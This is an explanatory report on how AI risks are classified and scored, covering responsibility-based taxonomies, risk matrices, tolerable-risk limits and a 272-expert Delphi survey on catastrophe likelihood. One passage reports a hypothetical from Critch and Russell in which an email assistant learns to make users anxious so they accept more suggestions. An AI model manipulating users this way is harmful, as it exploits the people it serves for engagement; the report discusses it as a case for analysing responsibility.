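A taxonomy can identify the responsible party more directly if it classifies harms by who is responsible. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) does this for harms to whole societies. It borrows fault trees from safety engineers, who use them to work through every way a machine might fail. Its tree has five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. Each "no" leads to one of the taxonomy's types of harm, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

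| Question | If the answer is no | Remedies that Critch and Russell discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Regulators who can see how many companies' algorithms interact |
| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Professional standards; systems that limit their own impact |
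| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Measuring whether people benefit, instead of how much they use the product |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Outside audits and binding industry rules |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Safeguards that criminals cannot strip out of the software |

If the answer to the last question is yes, the harm is type 6, state weaponisation. Here Critch and Russell hope, without much confidence, that AI could help states negotiate and so give them fewer reasons to fight.

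The taxonomy's real-world example of type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to each other and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. No single firm had caused the crash. Type 1 is the closest of the six types to a coordination problem, because a regulator that audited each firm separately might find nothing wrong.

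The tree also shows how responsibility changes with what a company knows. In one of the paper's stories, an email assistant learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. The company doesn't know this is happening, so the harm is type 3 and the remedy is better design. In a later story, employees of another company warn that its product is harming users in a similar way, but the company carries on because the product is profitable. This harm is type 4, and somebody outside the company has to step in.

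But the questions are all about a technology's creators, and the person who does the damage is often someone else. Critch and Russell illustrate criminal weaponisation (type 5) with a delivery-drone program that criminals alter so that the drones carry explosives. The program's creators presumably wanted to deliver parcels, so a reader who followed the tree literally would never reach type 5.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies another gap in the tree, which doesn't account for how many people it takes to cause a catastrophe. That number affects who can prevent one. If a plot needs hundreds of people, one of them may talk to the police, but if it needs only one person and a capable model, the model's developer may be the only other party able to notice.

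### Misuse, accident and structure

Many discussions of AI use a simpler division between misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which the system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accept that the division is useful but object that it directs attention to the last step before the harm, so policymakers focus on the malicious user in cases of misuse and on the engineer in cases of accident.

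The main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped a little, but they would have faced the same pressures.

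Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and competition around a technology. They compare this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. A risk has structural causes when it would stay about the same even if one person or company behaved differently. This is nearly the same as testing whether one actor is enough to address the risk, so their taxonomy bears most directly on coordination. Legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives within a country, but governments have to agree to change them between countries.

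The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three similar categories:

- **Malicious use**: criminal content such as scams and fake sexual images, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions**: unreliable systems, and loss of control over AI.
- **Systemic risks**: effects on jobs, and on people's ability to make their own choices.

"Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread use across society, which differs slightly from "structural". Job losses could be systemic without any race between companies, while the race that led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake would not count as systemic because it involved only one firm's test cars. The European Union's AI Act uses the word in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which points back to the companies that develop them. Two officials who agree that systemic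 risks need urgent attention could still have different risks and different companies in mind.

The other difficulty is deciding who is to blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a blog post about risks to humanity's survival, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks the word "structural" is the one that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Either word can make a negligent company seem less responsible, so it seems safest to treat structure as an additional cause. Uber's leaders, for example, were responsible for the pressure on their engineers, whatever their competitors were doing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* likewise warns that a separate category of structural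 risks would have vague boundaries and overlap with accidents and misuse.

### Sorting by what is known

Long before the current AI debate, the risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn helped to develop a way of sorting risks by the state of knowledge about them. It became part of a wider tradition called risk governance, which deals with how public bodies, experts and citizens make decisions about risk together. The less the facts can settle a question, the more kinds of people should help answer it.

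| Type of risk | Why it is difficult | Example | Who should take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | It isn't: people understand the cause and agree on the remedy | A factory machine without a guard | The responsible agency |
| Complex | Many factors lie between cause and effect | Health effects of toxic substances | The agency and experts from several fields |
| Uncertain | Science can give only rough limits for the likelihood or the damage | Earthquakes | These, plus industry and the people directly affected |
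| Disputed (Klinke and Renn call it "ambiguous") | People disagree about what the facts mean or which values matter | Genetically modified crops | All of these, plus the wider public |

Experts can work out how a poison acts in the body. When the size of a danger is unknown, somebody has to decide how much to spend on an extra margin of safety, and the people who would pay for it or suffer without it have a claim to be heard. More data will not resolve a disagreement about values. Real risks usually combine these difficulties, though passive smoking is well understood and still disputed.

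This scheme helps correct the habit of sending every hard AI problem to technical experts. They can settle whether a chatbot confuses adult and child doses, but not whether a lonely teenager should have an AI companion. But it gives little guidance on who should carry out a decision or pay for it, and a wide consultation can take months.

### One election, five answers

Suppose that four days before a national election, a consultancy working for one of the parties uses a general-purpose AI model to write 40,000 social media posts. The posts falsely claim that polling stations in certain districts have moved. The platform's ranking software shows them to more and more people because users keep sharing them, and a popular chatbot begins to repeat the claim to voters who ask where to vote. (The case is invented.)

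| Way of sorting | How it classifies the campaign | Who comes to mind first |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | The consultancy, and whoever can prosecute it |
| Subject | Disinformation and influence at scale (4.1) | The election authority |
| Accountability | Wilful indifference (type 4) | The model's developer, and outside auditors |
| Misuse, accident or structure | Malicious use with structural causes | The consultancy, but also the parties and platforms acting together |
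| State of knowledge | Partly simple, partly disputed | The election authority for the facts, the wider public for the rules |

Critch and Russell list misinformation among the side effects that a company may tolerate in pursuit of profit or influence. Because their decision tree concerns the creators of AI, it points to the model's developer if the developer foresaw misinformation campaigns and released the model without adequate safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service had trained its own model to run such a campaign, the same misinformation would count as state weaponisation, and diplomats would have to deal with it.

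The structural causes come from competition. Each party may fear that its rivals will run such a campaign if it does not, and each platform earns money from posts that people share. If this consultancy refused the job, another would probably take it.

Under the last scheme, the location of a polling station is a simple matter, which the election authority can settle by publishing the right address. What a platform may delete is disputed, because people disagree about where exaggeration or satire ends and deception begins. Voters and parties should have a say in that well before the election.

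Subdomain 3.1 covers false information that AI systems spread inadvertently, and 4.1 covers deliberate campaigns, so the same false sentence belongs in 4.1 when the consultancy posts it and in 3.1 when the chatbot repeats it. Other classifications divide these harms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats influence and manipulation as malicious use, though it acknowledges that some of the harm is unintentional. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts false and misleading content, and its lasting effects on public debate, in an "information integrity" category separate from misuse and crime.

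These answers are compatible. A prosecutor can punish the consultancy, but not within four days. The developer can close the consultancy's account, and the chatbot's operator can correct the false replies. The taxonomies identify actors who could respond, but choosing between them requires evidence about where the campaign could best be stopped.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by humans. So AI can write this material about as well as human propagandists, but getting posts in front of readers often costs more than writing them. The report also finds that labels identifying content as AI-generated have not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

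That makes the platform a better place to intervene than most of the headings suggest. The list of seven actor roles also has no entry for platforms, although one could count as a deployer of its ranking software. An expert whom MIT quotes on the website of its expert study compares AI as a whole to social media. The expert says that individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share, but that platforms are "the best point of intervention". By the same reasoning, the expert holds the companies that build AI more responsible than the people who use it.

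None of the five schemes, except perhaps the structural one, shows whether the platforms must act together. If three platforms remove the posts and a fourth does not, voters on the fourth still see them, but the other three have protected their own users. The benefits of their efforts roughly add up, unlike those of precautions against the theft of model weights. A platform might still leave the posts up if it expected to lose users to a laxer rival.

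### Objections to sorting at all

The categories can overlap. If the media regulator and the police are both responsible for disinformation, each may leave it to the other. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some risks span several of their domains, and they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way as the team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes its categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

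Overlap between categories does little harm to someone who is only searching for risks, just as a library book listed under two subjects is easier to find. It becomes a problem when a government uses the categories to divide up duties or money. The government can solve this by naming a lead body for each risk instead of each category. Categories that never overlap are easy to make but may be useless. Critch and Russell note that one could sort harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. This would put every harm in exactly one category without teaching anyone anything about it.

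A harder complaint to answer is that most harms have several causes. The polling-station posts needed a dishonest consultancy, a model that complied, a platform that spread them and voters who believed them. Any taxonomy that allows only one cause per risk will overlook the other responsible parties. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that a longer chain of causes gives policymakers more places to break it, which is a good reason to classify the same risk under several taxonomies. But this also makes the list of responsible parties longer, and if everyone is on the list, each can again wait for the others to act. Someone then has to judge how much each could do, as the 272 experts did when they rated the seven roles separately for each risk.

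How often documents mention a risk is a poor guide to its importance. Only 7% of the repository's source documents mention risks from interacting AI systems, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems, but a topic may be rare because it is unimportant or because it is new. In the company documents that Saeri and colleagues examined, five risks, including discrimination and fraud, made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or the concentration of power, which experts placed among the most severe risks.

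Slattery and colleagues agree that their database contains no measure of likelihood or severity. They use the counts mainly to find neglected topics, such as harms that arise before a model is deployed, which is sensible. Their suggestion that regulators might focus on the share of risks that comes from human decisions is weaker, because a share of entries is easily mistaken for a share of the danger. If a new document added to the database split fraud into ten kinds of scam, the human share would rise even though the danger had not changed.

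## Scoring risks by likelihood and severity

Ranking risks by danger requires estimating how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives the **expected harm**, which is the average damage over many repetitions of the same situation. A scam with a 50% chance of costing its victims $2 million next year has an expected harm of $1 million. So does a break-in with a 1% chance of costing $100 million.

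NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, takes roughly this approach. Its chapter *Framing Risk* draws on ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. Under that standard, organisations analyse likelihood and consequences, then compare the results with criteria they chose beforehand. Neither document requires them to multiply likelihood by severity. NIST advises organisations to treat the highest risks most urgently and thoroughly, and says low risks can wait. It also says that if severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop until someone can manage the risk.

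ISO and NIST are both revising their texts. ISO closed comments on a committee draft of the new edition on 1 March 2026, but had not replaced the 2018 edition by June. NIST was still working on its revision in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would not change how scores are calculated, but organisations that use NIST's framework as a checklist may be less likely to score a risk it no longer mentions.

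### The risk matrix

Few organisations can estimate probabilities precisely, so many use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each band has a number, and multiplying the two numbers gives the score. In the grid below, both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into three equal bands. A severity of 1 is the worst harm on the scale.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
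|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability (3)** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Medium probability (2)** | 2 | 4 (risk A) | 6 |
| **Low probability (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 (risk B) |

Risk A has a probability of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34, so it just reaches the middle band on both scales and scores 2 × 2 = 4. Risk B has a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.99. It just misses the middle band for probability but is in the top band for severity, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. The matrix ranks A first, but B's expected harm (0.32 × 0.99, or about 0.32) is nearly three times A's (0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12).

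The same grid also gives equal scores to very different risks. A risk with a probability and severity of 0.01 gets the same score of 1 as a risk with 0.33 for both, although the second has more than a thousand times the expected harm. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, despite their use in fields from terrorism risk analysis to road building.

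Matrices can do even worse when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Suppose a grid has only two bands on each scale, divided at one half, and the probability and severity of every risk on a list add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 scores 2 × 1 = 2, and its expected harm is 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 scores only 1 × 1 = 1, but its expected harm is 0.14. Whenever two risks on this list have different scores, the one with the lower score has the higher expected harm, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's result, points out that such lists are quite common because many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones.

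Multiplying the band numbers is also questionable, because a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Suppose probability and severity are each scored in five bands, and each band is ten times the one below. A risk in band 1 for probability and band 5 for severity then has about the same expected harm as a risk in band 3 for both, but the first scores 5 and the second scores 9. Adding the band numbers would correctly give both risks the same score, 6.

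People also interpret the labels differently. Another post on the same blog, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people differed widely over the meaning of words for likelihood, even after receiving guidelines. It also cites Hubbard's finding that 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When most scores are that close together, one person changing a score can move a risk past much of the list.

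Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, defends matrices because they keep workshops focused and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them, not abandoning them. This is a good argument for using matrices to prompt discussion, but it doesn't justify relying on the scores. A hospital could reasonably use a matrix to get its pharmacist and its web team talking about the chatbot without using the scores to allocate its safety budget.

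### Averages and rare catastrophes

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the bands with ranges of values and probability distributions. A distribution gives a probability for each possible size of harm instead of one overall figure. The example below is invented.

| Deaths in a year | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
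| 10 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The average is about 111 deaths a year, but no single year has close to that number. In nine years out of ten nobody dies, so a government that looked only at recent experience would think the risk trivial. About 90% of the average comes from the event in the last row, which nobody has observed. If its true probability is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the average rises to about 1,000.

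A risk that kills 111 people every year can have the same average annual death toll as a rare event that kills a million. Better daily practice and ordinary insurance might deal with the first risk, but they would be little use against the second, for which a government would need prevention and emergency plans. Telling the two apart requires the distribution of possible death tolls, because their averages are the same.

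### Limits on tolerable risk

Neither an average nor a distribution settles how much risk is too much. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has yearly limits for this. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives the following guidelines:

| Event | Guideline for the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
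| Death of a particular member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

Between the upper and lower limits, a risk is tolerable if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator has to take each further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide to assessing major chemical sites, put the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that, close to the upper limit, operators should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. On that basis, an operator near the limit would have to spend £10 million to prevent one expected death, but not £20 million.

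The withdrawn guidance preferred to count expected deaths, which gives one accident that kills 100 people the same weight as 100 accidents that kill one person each. It did so because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. This approach is defensible for a chemical plant, since the country survives an accident and can learn from it, but it is harder to defend for a catastrophe from which a society could not recover, because there would be no later years with fewer deaths to offset it.

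The limits depend partly on political judgement. HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 deaths on a decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Ministers had decided that the risk to people living nearby was just tolerable after improvements. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report on the UK's nuclear industry, argues that the government should define tolerable risk because regulators often make overly cautious and costly decisions. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its framework.

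Forecasts about AI often cover several years, so people have to convert them before comparing them with a yearly limit. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years, and an equal chance in each year. The chance of avoiding it for all five years is 0.9, so the chance of avoiding it in one year is the fifth root of 0.9, or about 0.979. The yearly probability is therefore about 2.1%:

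1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/5) ≈ 0.021

Dividing a 10% chance over five years by five gives 2% a year, which is close enough, but the shortcut fails for large probabilities. A 90% chance over five years is about 37% a year, whereas dividing by five gives 18%. Both conversions assume an equal chance in each year, which is doubtful for AI because the models are changing so fast that most of the 10% could fall in the fifth year.

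If the event would kill 50 people or more, 2.1% a year is about a hundred times HSE's limit. The comparison is imperfect because the limit applies to a single industrial site, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different types of risk. A hundred independent sites that each just met the limit would together have a yearly chance of about 2%. A limit for each company therefore does not cap the risk from the whole industry, and somebody has to set an industry-wide limit separately.

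NIST prescribes no limit on acceptable risk and leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where no established guidelines exist. A company has a reason to set a high limit when the harms fall mostly on other people.

### Scoring without a track record

HSE could count the deaths on building sites, but nobody has a comparable count of disasters caused by AI systems that escape their developers' control. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), distinguish risk, where people can estimate likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. A government may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks, for example, without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become.

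When data are lacking, risk scores usually rely on **expert judgement**, as in the study of 272 experts. But *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, notes that experts disagree about what the AI risks are as well as how likely they are. Combining their estimates also requires choosing how to average them. If one expert gives a probability of 10% and another gives 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 1%. The choice of average therefore changes the score about fivefold, and neither average shows that the two estimates differed by a factor of 100.

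**Scenarios** break one hard estimate into smaller ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, step by step from the initial hazard to the harm. An analyst can then estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Take the stolen model weights again, with invented figures:

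| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Thieves steal the weights this year | 20% |
| They get the model running without safeguards | 50% |
| They use it to attack a power grid | 10% |
| The attack causes a long blackout | 10% |

Multiplying these gives 0.1%. If each true figure is twice the estimate, the true probability is 1.6%, 16 times as high. The estimate also leaves out every route to a blackout that the analyst didn't think of. Scenarios are probably more useful for finding places to intervene than for estimating likelihood. The grid operator could work on the last step without knowing how likely the theft is.

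**Precaution** means acting against a serious harm before there is proof that it will happen. NIST gives this some support by warning that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily low, though it is not necessarily high either. HSE warns that rules based on unrealistic worst cases can alarm the public and cost far more than they are worth. Delay can also harm people, for example if the delayed system would have caught cancers that doctors miss. Precaution therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is irreversible and the delay would be short or do little damage.

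Régis and colleagues discuss a guide from Mila, a Montreal AI institute, that proposes relying less on prediction. Governments could make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm spreads, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand is safer whether or not an attacker uses AI, and whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 20%. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that risk management does not suit generative AI at all, because these systems continually adapt and interact with complex human systems in ways that nobody can specify in advance.

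The argument is stronger against precise scores than against scoring in general. Resilience also costs money, and a town that can afford hand-operated pumps or a backup for its hospital's records, but not both, still has to judge which failure would be worse and which is more likely.

### What a severity score leaves out

Expected harm measures how bad a problem is, but a budget should go where it will prevent the most harm. That depends on **tractability**, or how much of a risk a given effort would remove. In this invented example, a government has $10 million to spend on reducing one of two risks.

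| | Scams that use cloned voices | Attacks on small water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $900 million | $200 million |
| Share that $10 million would prevent | 0.5% | 15% |
| Harm prevented | $4.5 million | $30 million |
| Harm prevented minus cost | −$5.5 million | $20 million |

The scams rank first by expected harm, at more than four times the figure for the utilities. Adding tractability reverses the order, and on these figures the spending on scams would not pay for itself. The scams still matter, but if nobody knows how to stop them, a smaller sum may be better spent on research.

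Effective altruists, who try to work out where money does the most good, often add **neglectedness**, which is how little effort already goes into a problem. The first few million dollars usually buy the cheapest and most effective measures, so an extra dollar tends to achieve more where people have spent little. Neglectedness is therefore a useful rule of thumb when tractability is unknown. But the 15% in the table is already an estimate of what the next $10 million would do, so raising the score for neglectedness would count the same advantage twice. A problem may also be neglected because people tried to solve it and nothing worked.

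Analysts looking for measures to assess could start with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks. It sorts them by who would carry them out and which risk they address, among other things, but none of its taxonomies covers cost or effectiveness. Most of the measures an official might consider still lack estimates of cost and effectiveness.

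Tractability also depends on who is acting. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told operators to ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and then why they had not done it. This works for a chemical plant because the operator controls the valves. But suppose five AI developers could each spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $200 million of harm in total, but only if all five took it. A developer that asks what it can do alone will correctly answer "nothing" and list the risk as intractable, even though the five together would prevent $4 of harm for every dollar they spent. A ranking that scores each actor's options separately will therefore rank the risks that need joint action too low.

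### Whether to use numbers at all

Numbers make different kinds of risk comparable. A draft that NIST published on 22 October 2026, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, promotes describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against everything else that needs money. Numbers also make assumptions easier to correct. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 10% chance and 20 of them happen, the forecaster has evidence that the estimates were too low. If the forecaster had only called the events "possible", no outcome could have shown the forecast to be wrong.

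People who refuse to state a probability still make a judgement about it when they decide whether to act. If a government cares only about average losses and declines to spend $5 million to remove a risk of $1 billion in damage, it is acting as if the probability were below 0.5%. It may have good reasons for thinking so, but nobody can examine them until it states the figure.

The main objection to numerical estimates is that a precise guess can be worse than admitting ignorance. A guess of 3.7% looks like a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet, and the person who made it may have left by the time someone uses it to allocate money. NIST warns that risk measures can be oversimplified or gamed, and that people may come to rely on them in unexpected ways. Harms such as the loss of a shared reality also have no natural unit of measurement, so a rule that counts only measurable losses will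 tend to give fraud priority over damage to public debate.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank types of AI harm using the order of severity levels instead of numerical severity scores. They note that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, and argue that an order is easier to defend than a score. Their method measures how far each type of harm is concentrated at particular levels of severity. In a public collection of incidents, political and physical harms ranked highest, and the ranking stayed stable when they changed the number of annotations. However, the method relies on past harms, so it can't rank a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Officials also can't use an order alone to decide whether preventing one severe harm is worth allowing ten moderate ones.

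Ranges are a better compromise for most purposes. Suppose one risk has a yearly probability between 0.1% and 1% and would cost $10 billion, while another has a probability between 20% and 40% and would cost $5 million. The first has an expected harm of $10 million to $100 million a year, and the second $1 million to $2 million. The first ranks higher by this measure even though its probability is uncertain by a factor of ten. If a third risk has an expected harm of $5 million to $50 million, its range overlaps with the first, and the two should be ranked as tied. Funding should then go to whichever is cheaper to reduce.

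## What 272 experts said about severity and responsibility

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published the largest expert ranking of AI risks so far. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm instead of giving a single severity score, so someone who expected moderate damage but feared a disaster could record both opinions. The experts also judged who would suffer from each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

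### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, a survey with several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher has no reason to defer to a famous professor. The written reasons also help clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

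The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, other participants' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. The form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

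The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT repository's taxonomy. For each one, the experts spread their points over these levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
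| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The full scale covers seven other kinds of harm, including loss of privacy and damage to infrastructure. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland. A loss of more than $100 billion therefore counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

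Each expert rated severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### The most severe risks

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

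| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

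The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the researchers calculated average severity. They numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each by its share of the points. An expert who put 20 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic would produce:

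(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

The top five risks are within 0.05 of each other on this scale, and a partly different group of experts rated each one, so their order means very little. Which risks make the top five also depends on the measure. The experts gave AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave false information a lower chance, but it made the top five because its average severity was higher.

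Two risks can have the same average severity but very different chances of disaster, as in this invented example:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 10% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 0% | 5% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |

A is twice as likely as B to end in catastrophe. If we value each level at the smallest financial loss it covers, A's expected loss is about $20 billion and B's is about $10 billion. The average doesn't show this difference because it counts every step up the scale equally, although most steps multiply the loss by about a hundred. A government worried about disasters should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe and ignore the average.

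### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

Some of the experts had financial losses in mind, so the percentages in the results don't all refer to a million deaths. One pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. This would count as catastrophic in the study even if society as a whole were flourishing.

Another expert wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is apparently the study's $100 billion spread over five years. Respondents estimated how likely each level of harm was over the whole period, which could be read as harm from one enormous event or the total from many small ones. For fraud, the rating depends on which reading they used, because ordinary scams can add up to $100 billion without a single disaster.

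The money scale also has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no matching level to choose. The researchers had originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cost more than that every year. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would make the survey too demanding. They also concede that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

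It was also unclear whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm that AI adds. One expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The formula seems deadly compared with an accurate blood test, but much less so if those patients' insurance would not have paid for the test.

Risks that make other risks worse caused a similar problem. Slattery described one of these, competitive dynamics, to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe products. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other entries on the list already covered its consequences. Both approaches are sensible, but a ranking that mixes them compares scores that include indirect harms with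 scores that leave them out.

The percentages can't be added up because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". With 18 risks that each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if a single event would set off all 18. The survey had no question about the overall chance, and MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes a warning from the researchers against combining the figures.

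### What mitigation would change

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' average severity rating fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. But they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). They put it at 5% or more for all 24 risks.

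Some experts gave reasons in their comments. One expected cyberattacks to be a permanent problem. Another thought power centralisation would be especially hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it, and so to build more. A third observed that the likely measures address safety rather than competition, and that antitrust cases are slow.

Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop, falling nearly 60%, from 16.6% to 7%. Dangerous capabilities fell by about 45%. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the larger drops: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or risks that start high may have more room to fall. The last explanation cannot fully explain the drop in competitive dynamics, which started lower than dangerous capabilities but fell by about as many percentage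 points.

One participant thought the industry could do some "very easy things" to slow a race. AI developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and use it to set minimum standards and police each other. Governments could help by making it easier for competitors to share information about incidents. This expert was less sure what would work between countries.

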